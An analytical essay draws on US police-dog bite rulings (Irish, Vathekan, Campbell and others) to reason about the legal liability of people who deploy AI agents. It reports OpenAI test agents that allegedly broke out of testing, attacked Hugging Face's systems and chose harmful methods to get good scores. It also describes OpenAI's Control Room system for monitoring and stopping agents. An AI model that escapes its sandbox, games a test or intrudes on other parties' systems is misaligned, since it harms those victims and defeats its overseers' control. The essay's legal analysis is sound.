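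OC Sheriff's *Constitutional Policing Update* (2024), a police training bulletin, warns that a jury could also hold the other officers at Rosenbaum's arrest liable, although they had no control over Kurt. The trial judge decided this point and the officers did not challenge it on appeal, but the bulletin attributes it to the appeal judges.

### Seconds and severity

In a 2023 article in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, Wasilczuk criticises courts for understating how severe a dog's force is. The rulings give this criticism some support. King counts a trained police dog as a weapon and cites an estimate that its bite exerts 1,200 to 2,000 pounds per square inch. Yet judges often compare bites by how long they last, which is a poor guide to the injury. Putman's bite lasted around 30 seconds and was lawful. According to the Fourth Circuit (2023), it damaged an artery in his arm so badly that a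 surgeon had to repair it with a vein from his leg. Cameron argued that Bero had made the bite more painful by shifting its jaws, but the judges said the safety risks justified the hold anyway.

In reply, the police cite *Graham* itself, in which the Supreme Court told judges to allow for "split-second judgments" in tense and uncertain situations. An officer who calls a dog off too early may have to fight an armed man at close range. Judges who have watched a video several times can easily forget this risk.

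The need to decide quickly can excuse a mistake made under pressure. That is a good reply for Meunsaveng, who had a few seconds to react to a man jumping off a roof, although even he could perhaps have shouted a warning. It helps the other officers much less, because they had time to think. The San Jose police had been talking to Rosenbaum for six minutes before they released Kurt, and the Colorado deputies chose to send a dog into a quiet house before finding out who was inside.

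### Choosing an agent's task and permissions

AI operators make similar choices when they decide what task to give an agent, what to let it do along the way, and when to halt it. Two points about releasing dogs would be useful in a negligence claim against a private operator.

A broad order is itself a reason to blame the person who gave it. The Colorado deputies could not have predicted that Sig would bite a sleeping resident, but they knew that they had told the dog to bite anyone and that they had no idea who was in the house. Similarly, an operator who gives an agent hacking tools, an ambitious goal and a connection to the open internet may be unable to predict the victim, but he can see that there are many potential victims.

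The other is that the justification has to last. King relies on an earlier ruling that force lawful at the start of an encounter can become unlawful seconds later, once the reason for it has gone. Permissions could work the same way. If the florist lets her agent cancel bookings to remove duplicates from her own account, she has no reason to leave that permission on when she sends it to look for space in a full warehouse.

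Operators will seldom be able to claim an emergency. A company whose agent is fighting off a live cyberattack might deserve some of the leniency that courts show to police. OpenAI, however, faced no such emergency in its July test, because it chose when to run the test and under what conditions.

### Warning a stranger

A warning is harder to define for AI agents. A suspect who hears a handler shout can come out with his hands up. Hugging Face had no way to know OpenAI's agents were coming, and OpenAI did not know where they were going. Even if OpenAI had known and sent a warning, Hugging Face had nothing to surrender and would have needed the chance to refuse. Security firms usually get a company's written permission before they test its defences, and permission is a better model than a warning for an agent that is going to attack something.

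For everyday errands, a warning could be simple. The florist's agent could tell the warehouse that it is an AI agent and whom it works for, and ask the fishmonger before it touches his reservation. He would say no, and his fish would be fine. The agent could also give a contact address, which would make it easier to stop. Luethje could shout "I live here!" at the deputies, even if they allegedly took a minute to act on it, but the victim of an anonymous agent doesn't know whom to contact.

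The dog rulings also suggest that some messages would not count as warnings. A notice on a developer's website that its agents sometimes make mistakes would not, because the fishmonger will never read it, just as Cameron may never have heard the remark to the resident. A message that arrives when the agent is already inside a system may help the victim limit the damage, but it comes too late to be a warning, like a shout while Bero was already running. And if the majority in *Harrold* is right, even a clear and timely warning does not excuse harm that had no good reason behind it, such as an agent needlessly cancelling someone's reservation a minute after announcing that it would.

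The duty to warn has an exception for cases where a warning would be dangerous. An operator might argue that telling a criminal group about an agent investigating it would spoil the investigation. After *Cameron*, he would have to explain how the warning itself would add to the danger, not just show that the group was dangerous.

### Calling off an agent

OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes the closest equivalent to calling off a dog, a central system for tracking and stopping the jobs that run the company's models in research, including agents in training and in tests. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

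The Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026) explains how Control Room works. Other AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they detect a problem, they raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room. An agent has to call its model repeatedly as it works, and the next time the job makes a call, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the call if it does not. The delay can reach 35 seconds because this software relies on stored copies of earlier permissions. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

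Control Room is better than a command to a dog in one respect, because it does not depend on the agent's obedience. A bite-and-hold dog goes on biting until somebody intervenes, and Bero's handler had to force its jaws open. By contrast, if Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, it blocks all requests until it is working again.

But the 35 seconds begin when a person or monitoring program decides to stop the job. They exclude the time it takes to notice the problem and make that decision, so the comparable figure is the two seconds Meunsaveng needed to remove Bero once he had decided to, not Rosenbaum's twenty.

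For OpenAI in July, noticing took by far the longest. The agents spent two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, about 6,000 times as long as 35 seconds. The 17,600 hostile actions logged over five days averaged one every 25 seconds, so if they had been evenly spread, a 35-second delay would have let one or two more through. Stopping the agents instantly once it noticed them would therefore have gained OpenAI very little, but an alarm within an hour of the break-in, followed by a stop, would have shortened the intrusion by more than 98%.

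The decision to stop an agent can also go wrong. The French technology journalist Olivier (2026) reports in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* that an alert at OpenAI did not lead to the expected stop. In court, an ignored alert could be worse for an operator than no alert, because the operator would be in the position of Officer Dunn, who could see that Kurt was still biting Rosenbaum and had the means to stop it.

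OpenAI's other safeguards make it less dependent on reacting quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* emphasises keeping models in sandboxes, meaning closed test environments, during research. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now takes place without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. No person has to decide to stop the job in the case that matters most, and OpenAI could hardly call this precaution impractical now that it has adopted it.

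However, stopping the model may not stop the harm. A dog's bite ends when the dog lets go, but an agent may have left a program on someone else's server that keeps running after the model stops. The operator's duty to stop would then have to include telling the victim what the agent had done and helping to remove the program.

Control Room also doesn't help the florist, because it covers OpenAI's research. She can only use whatever stop button comes with the product she bought. If there isn't one, or if it takes an hour to work, the fishmonger may have a better claim against the developer than against her.

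Once an operator knows that an agent is doing harm, he can fairly be held to the few seconds a dog handler gets, even if the software runs for days. He has less excuse for delay than a police officer, because he has no handcuffs to fasten and no armed man in front of him. Before he knows, a limit of a few seconds would be absurd, because no one can watch thousands of agents continuously. But if the time ran only from when the operator found out, the law would reward operators who did not look. The deputy in *Miller* got extra time because he ran towards the scream, and an operator who does not check on his agents has made no comparable effort.

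The negligence formula B < P × L is a more sensible measure. The longer an agent runs unattended, the more harm it can do before anyone notices, so the operator should check more often, or pay for automatic monitoring, as the possible harm grows. An agent that can only read the florist's calendar could safely run all weekend, but one that can break into computers needs an alarm that works at night. An operator who can't provide that alarm is careless to start the agent at all.

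## Irish v. McNamara and the bite nobody ordered

Unlike Harrold, Cameron and Rosenbaum, whom the police had set out to catch, Daniel Irish was a police officer. In March 2022 he joined a chase in Minnesota, and the dog of a colleague, Deputy Keith McNamara, bit him instead of the man they were after. McNamara had released the dog on purpose but never wanted it to bite Irish. Irish sued him for excessive force. The trial judge let the claim go ahead, but the Eighth Circuit threw it out in July 2024.

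Hugging Face was an unintended victim too. Negligence law can cover unintended harm, but the Fourth Amendment and most laws against hacking apply only to people who act intentionally. It is unclear how that requirement applies to a person who deliberately sends out something that makes its own choices.

### The bite in the cemetery

A driver in Champlin, Minnesota, failed a sobriety test and fled police at up to 90 miles an hour. He lost control of his car near a cemetery, jumped the fence and ran. McNamara arrived about thirty seconds later, let his dog Thor out without a leash and lifted him over the fence, according to Irish's allegations and the camera footage recounted in *Daniel Irish v. Keith McNamara* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2023).

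McNamara's department requires handlers to give an audible warning before they release a dog, but he gave none. He later said the sirens were too loud and the radio channel too busy, although Irish alleges that he had the radio in his hand for about thirty seconds before letting Thor out. Once over the fence, McNamara repeatedly shouted "Get him!" Irish alleges that neither McNamara nor Thor could see the suspect.

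Irish drove into the cemetery, spotted the suspect on the far side of a ravine and opened his car door to shout at him. Thor bit Irish almost at once. McNamara was too far away to grab the dog, so he called "Come!" four times and "Out!" four times. Thor ignored the commands and kept biting for about twenty seconds, until McNamara pulled him off. When the officers sent Thor after the suspect again, the dog headed for Irish a second time, and McNamara had to turn him round. Another officer had announced on the radio that a dog was over the fence, but Irish says he never heard it.

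### What counts as intentional

An excessive force claim requires a seizure, and a seizure requires intent. The Supreme Court explained what kind of intent in *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989). As Preis recounts in *Officer Intent and Excessive Force*, police had chased a driver for twenty miles when they put a tractor-trailer across the road, allegedly behind a bend and without lights, and he crashed into it and died. The Court held that this was a seizure because the police had stopped him "through means intentionally applied". It contrasted this with an accident in which a parked police car slips its brake and pins a passer-by against a wall, which would not be a seizure even if the passer-by turned out to be a murderer on the run.

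Under *Brower*, police can also seize "an unintended person", as long as the detention itself is willful. This rule is easy to apply to a roadblock, which stops whoever drives into it, but harder to apply when an officer willfully releases a dog to catch one person and it bites another.

In *Torres v. Madrid* (2021), officers shot a woman as she drove away. She escaped, and police arrested her the next day. The Court held that the officers had seized her when the bullets struck, because they had used force with intent to restrain her. Accidental force is not a seizure, nor is force used for another purpose, such as a tap on the shoulder to get someone's attention. Judges should ask whether the officer's conduct "objectively manifests an intent to restrain", since they "rarely probe" officers' private motives, though lower courts have disagreed since then about how to read "rarely".

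### Two readings of "Get him!"

McNamara argued that Irish was like a bystander hit by a stray bullet. Most courts hold that police have not seized such a person, because the officers were shooting at somebody else. The trial judge, Ann Montgomery, rejected the comparison. A stray bullet misses a target the officer can see. On Irish's account, McNamara sent Thor after someone out of sight, knowing that Thor could not tell the suspect from anybody else and would bite the first person he found. The force was therefore "aimed at whomever the dog encountered first".

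Montgomery also called the bite a "highly unfortunate accident". This need not be inconsistent, because if Irish's allegations are true, the only accidental part was whom Thor bit.

On appeal, Judge Kobes (2024), in *Daniel Irish v. Keith McNamara*, thought the case looked more like a missed target. McNamara had told Thor to get the suspect, ordered him to let go of Irish, and then pointed him back at the suspect. Kobes also relied on an earlier Eighth Circuit case about an officer who shot someone while a medical reaction left him unable to tell reality from fiction. The court in that case treated the officer's actual state of mind as relevant. Kobes did not think *Torres* had settled the matter.

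McNamara's shouts of "Out!" are good evidence that he did not want Thor to bite Irish, but weaker evidence of what he intended half a minute earlier, when he released a dog that would allegedly bite anyone. Montgomery and Kobes reached different results partly because Montgomery focused on the release, while Kobes looked at the whole incident.

The appeal court held only that, as of March 2022, the law had not clearly established that an officer in Minnesota could seize a fellow officer with a dog "without subjectively intending to do so". It did not decide whether the bite was a seizure, or whether it was reasonable to release Thor without a warning. It also distinguished Irish, who had joined the chase, from "a traditional bystander". McNamara won on qualified immunity because the law was unclear. In a case against a private AI operator, a court would have to settle the unclear law, and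 the operator could not cite *Irish* as authority that people intend only the harm they have in mind.

### Wrong man, missed target or disobedient dog

Judges in these cases distinguish three situations:

- In a case of mistaken identity, the handler means the dog to bite the person it bites, but is wrong about who that person is. Courts find a seizure.
- When the force misses its target, the handler directs it at one person and it hits another. Most courts find no seizure.
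- When a dog acts on its own, nobody has ordered it to bite anyone. Courts find no seizure.

In *Szabla v. City of Brooklyn Park*, an officer's dog searching for a suspect bit an innocent man who had been sleeping in a park. The officer ordered the man to show his hands and held him until police were sure he was not the suspect. Montgomery thought *Szabla* had already settled Irish's case, because the Eighth Circuit let the excessive force claim go ahead in 2005 and such a claim requires a seizure. Kobes replied that the *Szabla* court had never discussed intent, and that the officer in that case had at least meant to detain the man in front of him.

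*Vathekan v. Prince George's County* (1998) is the strongest ruling for victims. An officer sent a dog into a house where he thought a burglar might be hiding. It found a woman asleep behind a closed door and seriously injured her head and face. The Fourth Circuit held that the officer had seized her, because he intended the dog to find and bite anyone inside. It made no difference that he would have left her alone if he had known she was innocent.

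Dogs that bite without an order are at the other extreme. Kobes (2024), in *Katie Whitworth v. Mark Kling*, describes a police dog, Dutch, who was off duty and playing fetch in his handler's garden in Arkansas. A guest, Katie Whitworth, came outside. The handler sent Dutch to his kennel, and Dutch was obeying when somebody laughed. He turned, charged at Whitworth and bit her arm. The court found no seizure because nobody had told Dutch to find or bite anyone.

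Elois Dunigan's case is less clear-cut. Police came to her house in Kalamazoo, Michigan, in 2001 to arrest her son, and one of them brought a dog called Kojak on a leash. Another officer pushed her, she stumbled towards Kojak, and he bit her leg three times. Baldock (2004), in *Dunigan v. Noble*, called the bites a "spontaneous response" and found that Kojak's handler had not seized her. But he wrote that Kojak had responded "as trained", by defending his handler. The bites were spontaneous only in the sense that nobody gave a command at the time, since somebody had taught Kojak to react like that. Similarly, if an AI agent picks a harmful method nobody requested because its training rewarded results, its developer could hardly call that a freak event.

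*Hansen v. City of St. Paul* is the clearest case of a police dog biting someone other than its target. A woman grabbed a fleeing suspect in a bear hug to keep him out of her house, and the dog chasing him bit her instead. The court found that the bite was not a seizure.

Thacker (2017), in *Christopher Maney v. Terence Garrison*, discusses a police dog bite that began without a command and that the officer then let continue. Officer Garrison and his dog Bikkel were tracking a robber through High Point, North Carolina, at night. Christopher Maney, a homeless man with no connection to the robbery, was crouching behind a bush. Garrison had shortened Bikkel's leash to three feet, but Bikkel lunged and bit Maney on the head. Garrison soon saw that he had the wrong man, because the robber was bald, Black and about five foot ten, while Maney was white, had hair and was five foot five. Garrison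 still told Maney to show his hands before calling Bikkel off, and Bikkel bit Maney twice more.

Thacker held that the first bite was not a seizure. The seizure began when Garrison realised what had happened and let the attack continue. The whole incident lasted about ten seconds, so an accident can become an intentional act within seconds. Garrison still got immunity. Judge Harris dissented, arguing that no reasonable officer could think he was allowed to detain a man by letting a dog maul him.

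The Fourth Circuit decided both *Vathekan* and *Maney*, and neither victim had done anything wrong. The cases differ in what each handler ordered and expected. Thacker noted that some police dogs bite the first person they meet, while Bikkel was supposed to bite only on command, in response to an attack, or when he found the person whose scent he was following. The less a dog discriminates, the harder it is for its handler to claim that he didn't mean it to bite the person it found.

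Which of these categories a case falls into depends on how someone describes the facts. In *Rogers v. City of Kennewick* (2006), the Ninth Circuit found that an officer had seized an innocent man. It assumed that the officer controlled the dog and had effectively ordered it to find and bite the person it was tracking. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the police officers' lawyer, Moberg, told the Supreme Court that the dog had unexpectedly left its handler and jumped a fence, which would mean it acted on its own.

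### Is sending it out enough?

Two appeal rulings in early 2026 show that the law is still unsettled. In the Eighth Circuit case, *Tina Hight v. Deputy Brian Williams*, an Arkansas deputy fired at a nine-pound Pomeranian mix running at him, and a bullet fragment hit the dog's owner in the leg. Stras (2026) said that intent depends on what an officer's actions convey, not on his private thoughts. The owner still lost, because everything the deputy did showed that he was trying to stop the dog, and "[t]he intent does not transfer" from the dog to its owner. Chief Judge Colloton agreed with the result but complained that this test contradicted *Irish*.

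A month later the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, went further. A Cleveland police officer running from an armed man in a dark boarding house had fired and hit his partner. Moore (2026), in *Kilnapp v. City of Cleveland*, held that if an officer deliberately fires in circumstances that show an intent to restrain, he seizes anyone the bullet hits. She rejected the reasoning in *Irish*. The officer still got immunity because the shooting came before *Torres*. Her rule is about guns, but she discussed the dog cases at length and agreed with *Rogers*.

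The best argument for Moore's approach is that the alternative rewards police for using indiscriminate weapons. A handler whose dog bites whoever it reaches could say of every innocent victim that he hadn't meant the dog to bite that person. Moore gives the example of an officer who chases a suspect into a dense crowd and fires into it, hoping to hit the suspect. If only the officer's intended target counts, a bystander he hits has no claim, and no court considers whether it was reasonable to shoot.

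Judge Bush, who dissented in part, replied that her rule treats an accident as an attack. An officer who aims at a gunman and hits his partner has made a terrible mistake, but he has not tried to restrain his partner. Bush conceded, however, that an officer who fires indiscriminately into a crowd does intend to put everyone within range at risk, so the whole crowd is his target. Irish could make much the same argument about a dog that bites the first person it meets, if his allegations about Thor are true.

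Moore also answered the worry about accidents by pointing out that a seizure alone does not make an officer liable, because the court must still ask whether the force was unreasonable. An officer who shoots a hostage while trying to save her may have seized her without violating her rights. A broad idea of intent works well under the Fourth Amendment, where the test of intent only decides which cases a court will examine. But it could turn a careless person into a criminal under a law that relies mostly on intent to separate the guilty from the innocent.

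Under Preis's proposed compromise, an officer would need to have acted for an investigatory purpose and with a seizure in mind, and the harm would need to be reasonably attributable to what he did. A court would ask how closely the harm was connected to what he deliberately did, a question courts already answer in negligence cases. It would not have to determine whether he meant to harm a particular person.

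### "This is really a negligence case"

Kobes ended his ruling against Whitworth by quoting the trial judge's remark, "This is really a negligence case." Whitworth had also sued Dutch's handler for negligence under Arkansas law, and the federal court sent that claim back to the state courts. There she could argue that a careful person would not let a police dog run loose with a guest in the house, and she would not have to prove that the handler meant Dutch to bite her.

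As the remark suggests, a victim who cannot prove intent may still have a good claim. State dog-bite statutes may also help. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Rare officer v. officer lawsuit over Hennepin County K9 mauling ordered thrown* (2024) reported that Minnesota's Supreme Court, in the same week as the *Irish* ruling, let a car dealership employee sue the State Patrol under the state's dog-bite statute over a dog's unprovoked attack.

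For people bitten by police dogs, however, negligence can be a poor substitute for an excessive force claim, because officers often have immunity under state law as well. Maney's battery claim failed because North Carolina protects officers who act without malice, and Preis considers the alternatives to an excessive force claim generally difficult to use. The remark therefore helps people harmed by a private company's AI agents more than it helped Whitworth.

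It may not be good enough for Hugging Face, which would struggle to recover purely financial losses in negligence and so would want to use the laws against hacking.

### Hacking laws and the missing culprit

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allows some victims to sue, in addition to criminal prosecution. It applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Congress chose the word "intentionally" in 1986 partly to spare people who open someone else's files by mistake. If the access is intentional, one part of the Act covers any resulting damage, even if the intruder did not mean to cause it. But the Act rules out lawsuits over the negligent design of software. California's computer crime law requires the defendant to have acted "knowingly". Trespass to chattels, an old tort that companies have used against spammers, also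 requires intentional interference with someone's property.

An AI agent can cause harm without anyone being liable under any of these laws. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were out of bounds, but nobody can sue an agent because it is not a legal person. OpenAI is a legal person, but says it did not know. The agents and the company together may have met all the law's requirements, but neither did alone. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin have proposed objective standards for AI to avoid this problem.

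English law solves half of the problem. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a hacker's intent need not be directed at any particular computer. Someone who sends out an agent to break into whichever company has the weakest security could not plead that he had never heard of the victim. But the offence also requires him to know that the access is unauthorised, and a company that believes its agents are attacking only its own test machines does not know that.

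### An agent told to pass a test

The agents attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that its records might help them. This was not a case of mistaken identity, because OpenAI had no outside target that they could have confused with Hugging Face. Nor did the agents miss their target, as they would have if a program they wrote to attack a test machine had accidentally spread to someone else's computer.

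If sending something out is enough to show intent, OpenAI looks guilty. It deliberately set thousands of agents to work on breaking into software, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and they then broke in. If the officer in *Vathekan* meant the dog to bite whoever was in the house, a court could say that OpenAI meant its agents to attack whatever kept them from a good score.

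This stretches *Vathekan* too far. The officer wanted the dog to bite someone in that house and left the dog to find out who was there. OpenAI wanted its agents to break into only test software. A police dog usually chooses only the victim of an attack its handler has ordered, while OpenAI's agents chose the victim and also decided to attack without an order.

In an example from Moore that fits OpenAI better, an officer is practising at a shooting range and a bullet hits a bystander. The officer fired on purpose, but Moore says the circumstances would rarely show an intent to restrain anyone. OpenAI's test was like a shooting range for hackers. If a stray shot from a range is not an intentional attack even under Moore's idea of intent, which is among the broadest in these cases, the break-in at Hugging Face probably wasn't one either. On the facts OpenAI admits, this is also a negligence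 case.

What OpenAI knew could change that. An officer who keeps shooting after he learns that bullets are passing through the back wall is no longer just practising. In tort law, a person generally intends a result if he wants it or knows that it is substantially certain to follow. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in May and June that its agents were getting out. Even if staff saw those signs, they would have known that a break-in was a serious risk, not that it was substantially certain. Ignoring that risk would be recklessness, which does not satisfy a law that requires intent.

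The florist is in a safer position than OpenAI because she asked only for a slot. If she had told her agent to cancel somebody's reservation and let it choose whose, she would have intended the loss, whoever suffered it. This distinction is sensible for AI operators in general. An operator who orders a harmful act intends it even if the agent picks the victim, but one who orders a harmless goal intends a harmful method only if he knows the agent is practically certain to use it.

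He can also come to intend the harm later, as Garrison did when he saw that Bikkel had the wrong man. If the florist gets a message that her agent is about to cancel a stranger's reservation and lets it continue, she can no longer call the cancellation an accident. If, as OpenAI says, it learned of the attack only from Hugging Face, it never had the choice Garrison had. But if someone at OpenAI saw what the agents were doing on 11 July and left them running, Hugging Face would have a much better case that the rest of the break-in was intentional.

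## Campbell v. Springboro and the supervisor who ignored the records

Jeffrey Kruithoff, the police chief of Springboro, Ohio, had more than two years to prevent a bite, while the handlers in the earlier cases had seconds or minutes. His department's only dog, Spike, missed training, worked for months with expired certificates and bit a growing share of the people he caught. Spike's handler, Officer Nick Clark, says he repeatedly told his superiors that the dog needed more training. Spike bit Samuel Campbell in October 2007 and Chelsie Gemperline a year later, and both sued Clark, Kruithoff and the city.

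In *Campbell, et al. v. City of Springboro, et al* (2012), Judge Donald, writing for the Sixth Circuit, let the claims against Clark and Kruithoff go to a jury but did not find anyone liable. The defendants had asked for summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial if no reasonable jury could find for the other side, so she had to accept the plaintiffs' version of any disputed facts, as the judges did in *Harrold*. The ruling matters for AI because it identifies facts that a jury could hold against a supervisor who was not present when the dog bit.

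### A dog unit with no supervisor

*Campbell v. City of Springboro, Ohio* (Dlott, 2011), the trial judge's opinion, gives the fullest account. Springboro had only a few violent crimes a year, and Kruithoff thought a dog could be useful for public relations. He let Clark choose the dog and the training program. Clark and Spike completed a 300-hour course at Lynwood Kennels, a company that trains police dogs, and received their state certificates in May 2005. Clark understood that they then had to train for eight hours every other week, because a dog's obedience can fade without practice.

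They often missed these sessions, and Spike had no training in the month before either bite. Clark testified that his sergeants refused him the time because they did not want him to work overtime, and that he complained to two lieutenants in a memo. The state certificates came up for renewal on 28 April and 12 May 2007, but Spike did not get new ones until 26 September. In the meantime, Clark took him out about ten times. Clark says that Kruithoff and a lieutenant knew about the lapse and decided to keep using the dog. Kruithoff denies knowing.

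The department's policy, which Clark had found on an expert witness's website, barred a decertified team from working until it was recertified. It was written as if a separate supervisor would check the team's training, but nobody had that job. The policy was in the chief's manual but missing from the sergeants' and patrol officers' manuals. One lieutenant testified that Clark "would know all of that and would let us know". Dlott concluded that Clark was essentially supervising himself. Clark said he was responsible for keeping Spike trained but could not authorise the training hours.

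### The bites

In the early hours of 21 October 2007, Campbell tried to return his girlfriend's car keys. She was asleep, and he pounded on her doors for so long that a neighbour called the police. When he heard sirens, he lay down near an outbuilding. Clark, who suspected an attempted burglary, put Spike on a twenty-foot line and went looking for him. Clark gave no warning before Spike bit Campbell's leg, and the bite lasted perhaps 30 to 45 seconds. Clark says he did not see Campbell until Spike bit him, but Campbell says their eyes had already met.

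Gemperline was 18 when police arrested her for underage drinking in October 2008. She slipped out of a handcuff, climbed out of a patrol car window and hid in a child's plastic playhouse. Spike leapt head first through the playhouse window and bit her thigh, leaving it permanently deformed. A sergeant testified that earlier that night, Clark had been reluctant to track another guest from the same party because he feared Spike would bite. Clark admitted that he had also expected the search for Gemperline to end in a bite.

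### How often Spike bit

Clark's supervisors reviewed a form every time he used Spike, but they never calculated how often the dog bit someone. Clark's annual reports contained the numbers they needed:

| Year | People caught | People bitten | Share bitten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 2006 | 14 | 5 | 36% |
| 2007 | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Total | 23 | 10 | 43% |

Donald describes the bites as increasingly frequent, but there were five in both 2006 and 2007, so a supervisor who counted only bites would have seen no change. The share of captures that involved a bite more than doubled because Spike caught fewer people.

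These numbers are too small to prove that Spike had become more aggressive. If the ten bites of 2006 and 2007 had been spread at random among the twenty people he caught, there would be about a 7% chance of at least five occurring in 2007. The people he found that year may also have moved or resisted more. Campbell cannot use his own bite as evidence that the department had been warned. Without it, the 2007 figure is four out of five, and some of those bites may have come after his.

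But a police chief can look into a problem without statistical proof. *Kerr v. City of West Palm Beach* (Tjoflat, 1989), an appeal ruling on a Florida dog unit, cites an expert who put the normal share for a properly trained and supervised unit at under 30%. Some departments automatically reviewed any unit above 20%. Under that rule, Spike's 36% for 2006 would have triggered a review almost ten months before he bit Campbell. A needless review would have taken somebody at Springboro a few hours.

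### How the records counted against each defendant

Clark's case depended on whether his use of force was reasonable. Donald thought a jury could find it unreasonable to send Spike after Campbell at all, because Clark had not kept up the dog's training and knew that Spike bit too much. Clark had also pulled Spike off Gemperline by choking him with his collar, without first trying a command. Donald saw this as a sign that Spike did not reliably obey commands, which could connect the poor training to Gemperline's injury. Lawyers still cite the ruling on this point. In *Harman v City of Canton et al* (2026), a complaint filed in January, the plaintiff accuses another Ohio officer of using a poorly trained dog on people who were neither fleeing nor threatening anyone.

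Kruithoff could not be liable merely because he was in charge. The plaintiffs had to show that he "at least implicitly authorized, approved, or knowingly acquiesced" in the violation. Donald wrote that Kruithoff had let Spike work after his training lapsed, had not required proper supervision or published an official policy, and had ignored Clark's complaints. She also called him "seemingly oblivious" to the increase in bites, which is hard to reconcile with the test because nobody can knowingly acquiesce in something he hasn't noticed. But if Clark's requests for training time reached Kruithoff, he at least knew that Spike's training was behind, even if he never looked at the bites.

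Later rulings suggest that statistics alone would not have been enough. In *Peatross v. City of Memphis* (2016), the family of a man shot by police sued the city's police director. Judge Keith cited *Campbell* to show that a supervisor need not be at the scene to be liable, but he also repeated an older rule that a supervisor is not liable for merely failing to act, even when there is a statistical pattern of misconduct. The Memphis director had allegedly done more than fail to act, since he had acknowledged a "dire need" to review the department's operations, changed nothing, and kept clearing officers who used excessive force. By contrast, the Sixth Circuit's *Crawford v. Tilley* (2021) dismissed a claim against the acting head of Kentucky's prisons because the complaint described no active wrongdoing by him.

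The claim against Springboro depended on deliberate indifference. In *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a city can be liable for poor training if the need for better training was so obvious that its policymakers must have been deliberately indifferent to it. A long run of violations can make the need obvious. Dlott let a jury decide whether Springboro met this standard. Cities have no qualified immunity, so Springboro could not appeal at that stage and the Sixth Circuit did not review her decision. *Campbell* is therefore only a trial judge's ruling on this point, and other cities have avoided liability. After a police dog killed Joseph Pettaway in Montgomery, Alabama, in 2018, his family settled with the handler, but a court cleared the city, according to ABC News' *Family agrees to settle lawsuit against officer*.

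### Judge McKeague's dissent

Judge McKeague agreed that Clark should face a jury, but only because Clark might have taken too long to call Spike off Campbell and used too rough a method with Gemperline. He considered the missed training "largely beside the point" because he thought judges should assess the force at the moment of the seizure, not the decisions that led up to it. That argument is weaker now that the Supreme Court has held, in *Barnes v. Felix*, that earlier events are relevant too.

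His argument about causation is better. He wrote that nobody seemed to dispute that Spike had behaved as Clark knew he was trained to behave. If so, more practice would not have prevented the bites. Donald replied in a footnote that the witnesses did disagree. The head of Lynwood Kennels testified that Spike was a bark-and-hold dog, and that such a dog should only bark at a person who gives up. Clark said this method did not apply when Spike was tracking a suspect, and that he expected the dog to bite even someone who cooperated unless he stopped it. Kruithoff thought Spike would not bite a person who kept still. One lieutenant agreed with Clark, and another thought any movement would lead to a bite.

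Donald is right that the testimony conflicted, but it matters who was telling the truth. If the trainer was right, Spike had picked up bad habits, and missed training is a likely cause. Clark admitted that in training, Spike sometimes bit when he should have barked and did not always let go on command. A broken electric collar may also have contributed. Dlott recounts that Spike wore one on duty until it stopped working sometime in 2007, the year he bit five of the six people he caught. But if Clark was right, Spike was doing his job, and the missed sessions probably made little difference. Kruithoff's mistake would then have been sending out a dog without knowing what it would do.

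McKeague also accused the majority of confusing the chief's liability with the city's. He argued that indifference to poor training may make a city liable, but that a supervisor is personally liable only if he was involved in the violation itself. *Peatross* partly supports him, because Keith noted an earlier ruling that deliberate indifference alone was not enough for a personal claim.

He argued, less convincingly, that Campbell's bite did not put Springboro on notice because no court had yet found it unconstitutional. Many police dog bites are lawful, but Campbell's claim was still undecided five years after the bite, and a city that waited for court rulings could ignore a dangerous dog for its whole career.

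### A department that threw its reports away

*Kerr* went further than *Campbell* because a jury had already found against the city of West Palm Beach and its former police chief. The trial judge set that verdict aside, and Tjoflat restored it.

The West Palm Beach dogs bit about half of the people they caught. Some bites were to be expected from bite-and-hold dogs, but 85% of the bites involved people suspected of non-violent offences. The chief and other senior officers reviewed a report on each use of force. Nobody added up the reports for each dog, and the department usually threw them away after 30 days. Officers kept photographs of the wounds in a "bite book", which the department later destroyed on its lawyer's advice. Handlers put a yellow star on their cars for each person caught.

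Tjoflat held that the jury could infer from the number of injuries that the city knew about the problem and chose to do nothing. He also relied on the testimony of an acting chief whom the city manager had told to look into the dog unit. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the acting chief took over in October 1984, after all three bites at issue. The reports are more damning, because the previous chief had read about the bites as they happened. The department's failure to add up the bites was part of what the city had done wrong and did not help its defence.

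### The missing national figures

A police chief who counts the bites has little to compare them with. The Marshall Project, a nonprofit news organisation, found that police dogs bite thousands of Americans a year but that nobody collects national data. With three partners, it spent a year examining more than 150 serious cases. These cases can show how badly dogs injure people, but not how often they bite, because they leave out arrests without a bite.

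Other counts are just as partial. The National Police Accountability Project cites at least 295 bites in US prisons from 2017 to 2022, of which 271 were in Virginia. It also cites a California report in which police dogs account for nearly 12% of the cases where police use of force caused severe injury or death. Kruithoff could not have used either figure to judge whether 36% was unusual, and the 30% norm in *Kerr* came from a single expert at a trial in the 1980s. Without better data, a city can more easily argue that the danger was not obvious. But Kruithoff could have compared Spike's 2005 and 2007 records without national data.

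### Handler, chief and city in an AI company

The engineer who launches an AI agent roughly corresponds to Clark, the manager who approves the launch and decides how much time the engineer gets for safety tests to Kruithoff, and the company to the city. The florist fills all three roles, but she knows only how her own few errands went. The agent's developer may hear from thousands of customers, so it is the one who can find out if the agent tends to cancel other people's reservations.

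The *Campbell* rules could apply directly to a police department that ran AI agents. A private company has less protection. OpenAI could be liable in negligence even if it merely missed the alleged signs that its agents were escaping, whereas a city that missed the same signs would have a good defence under section 1983 unless they were obvious.

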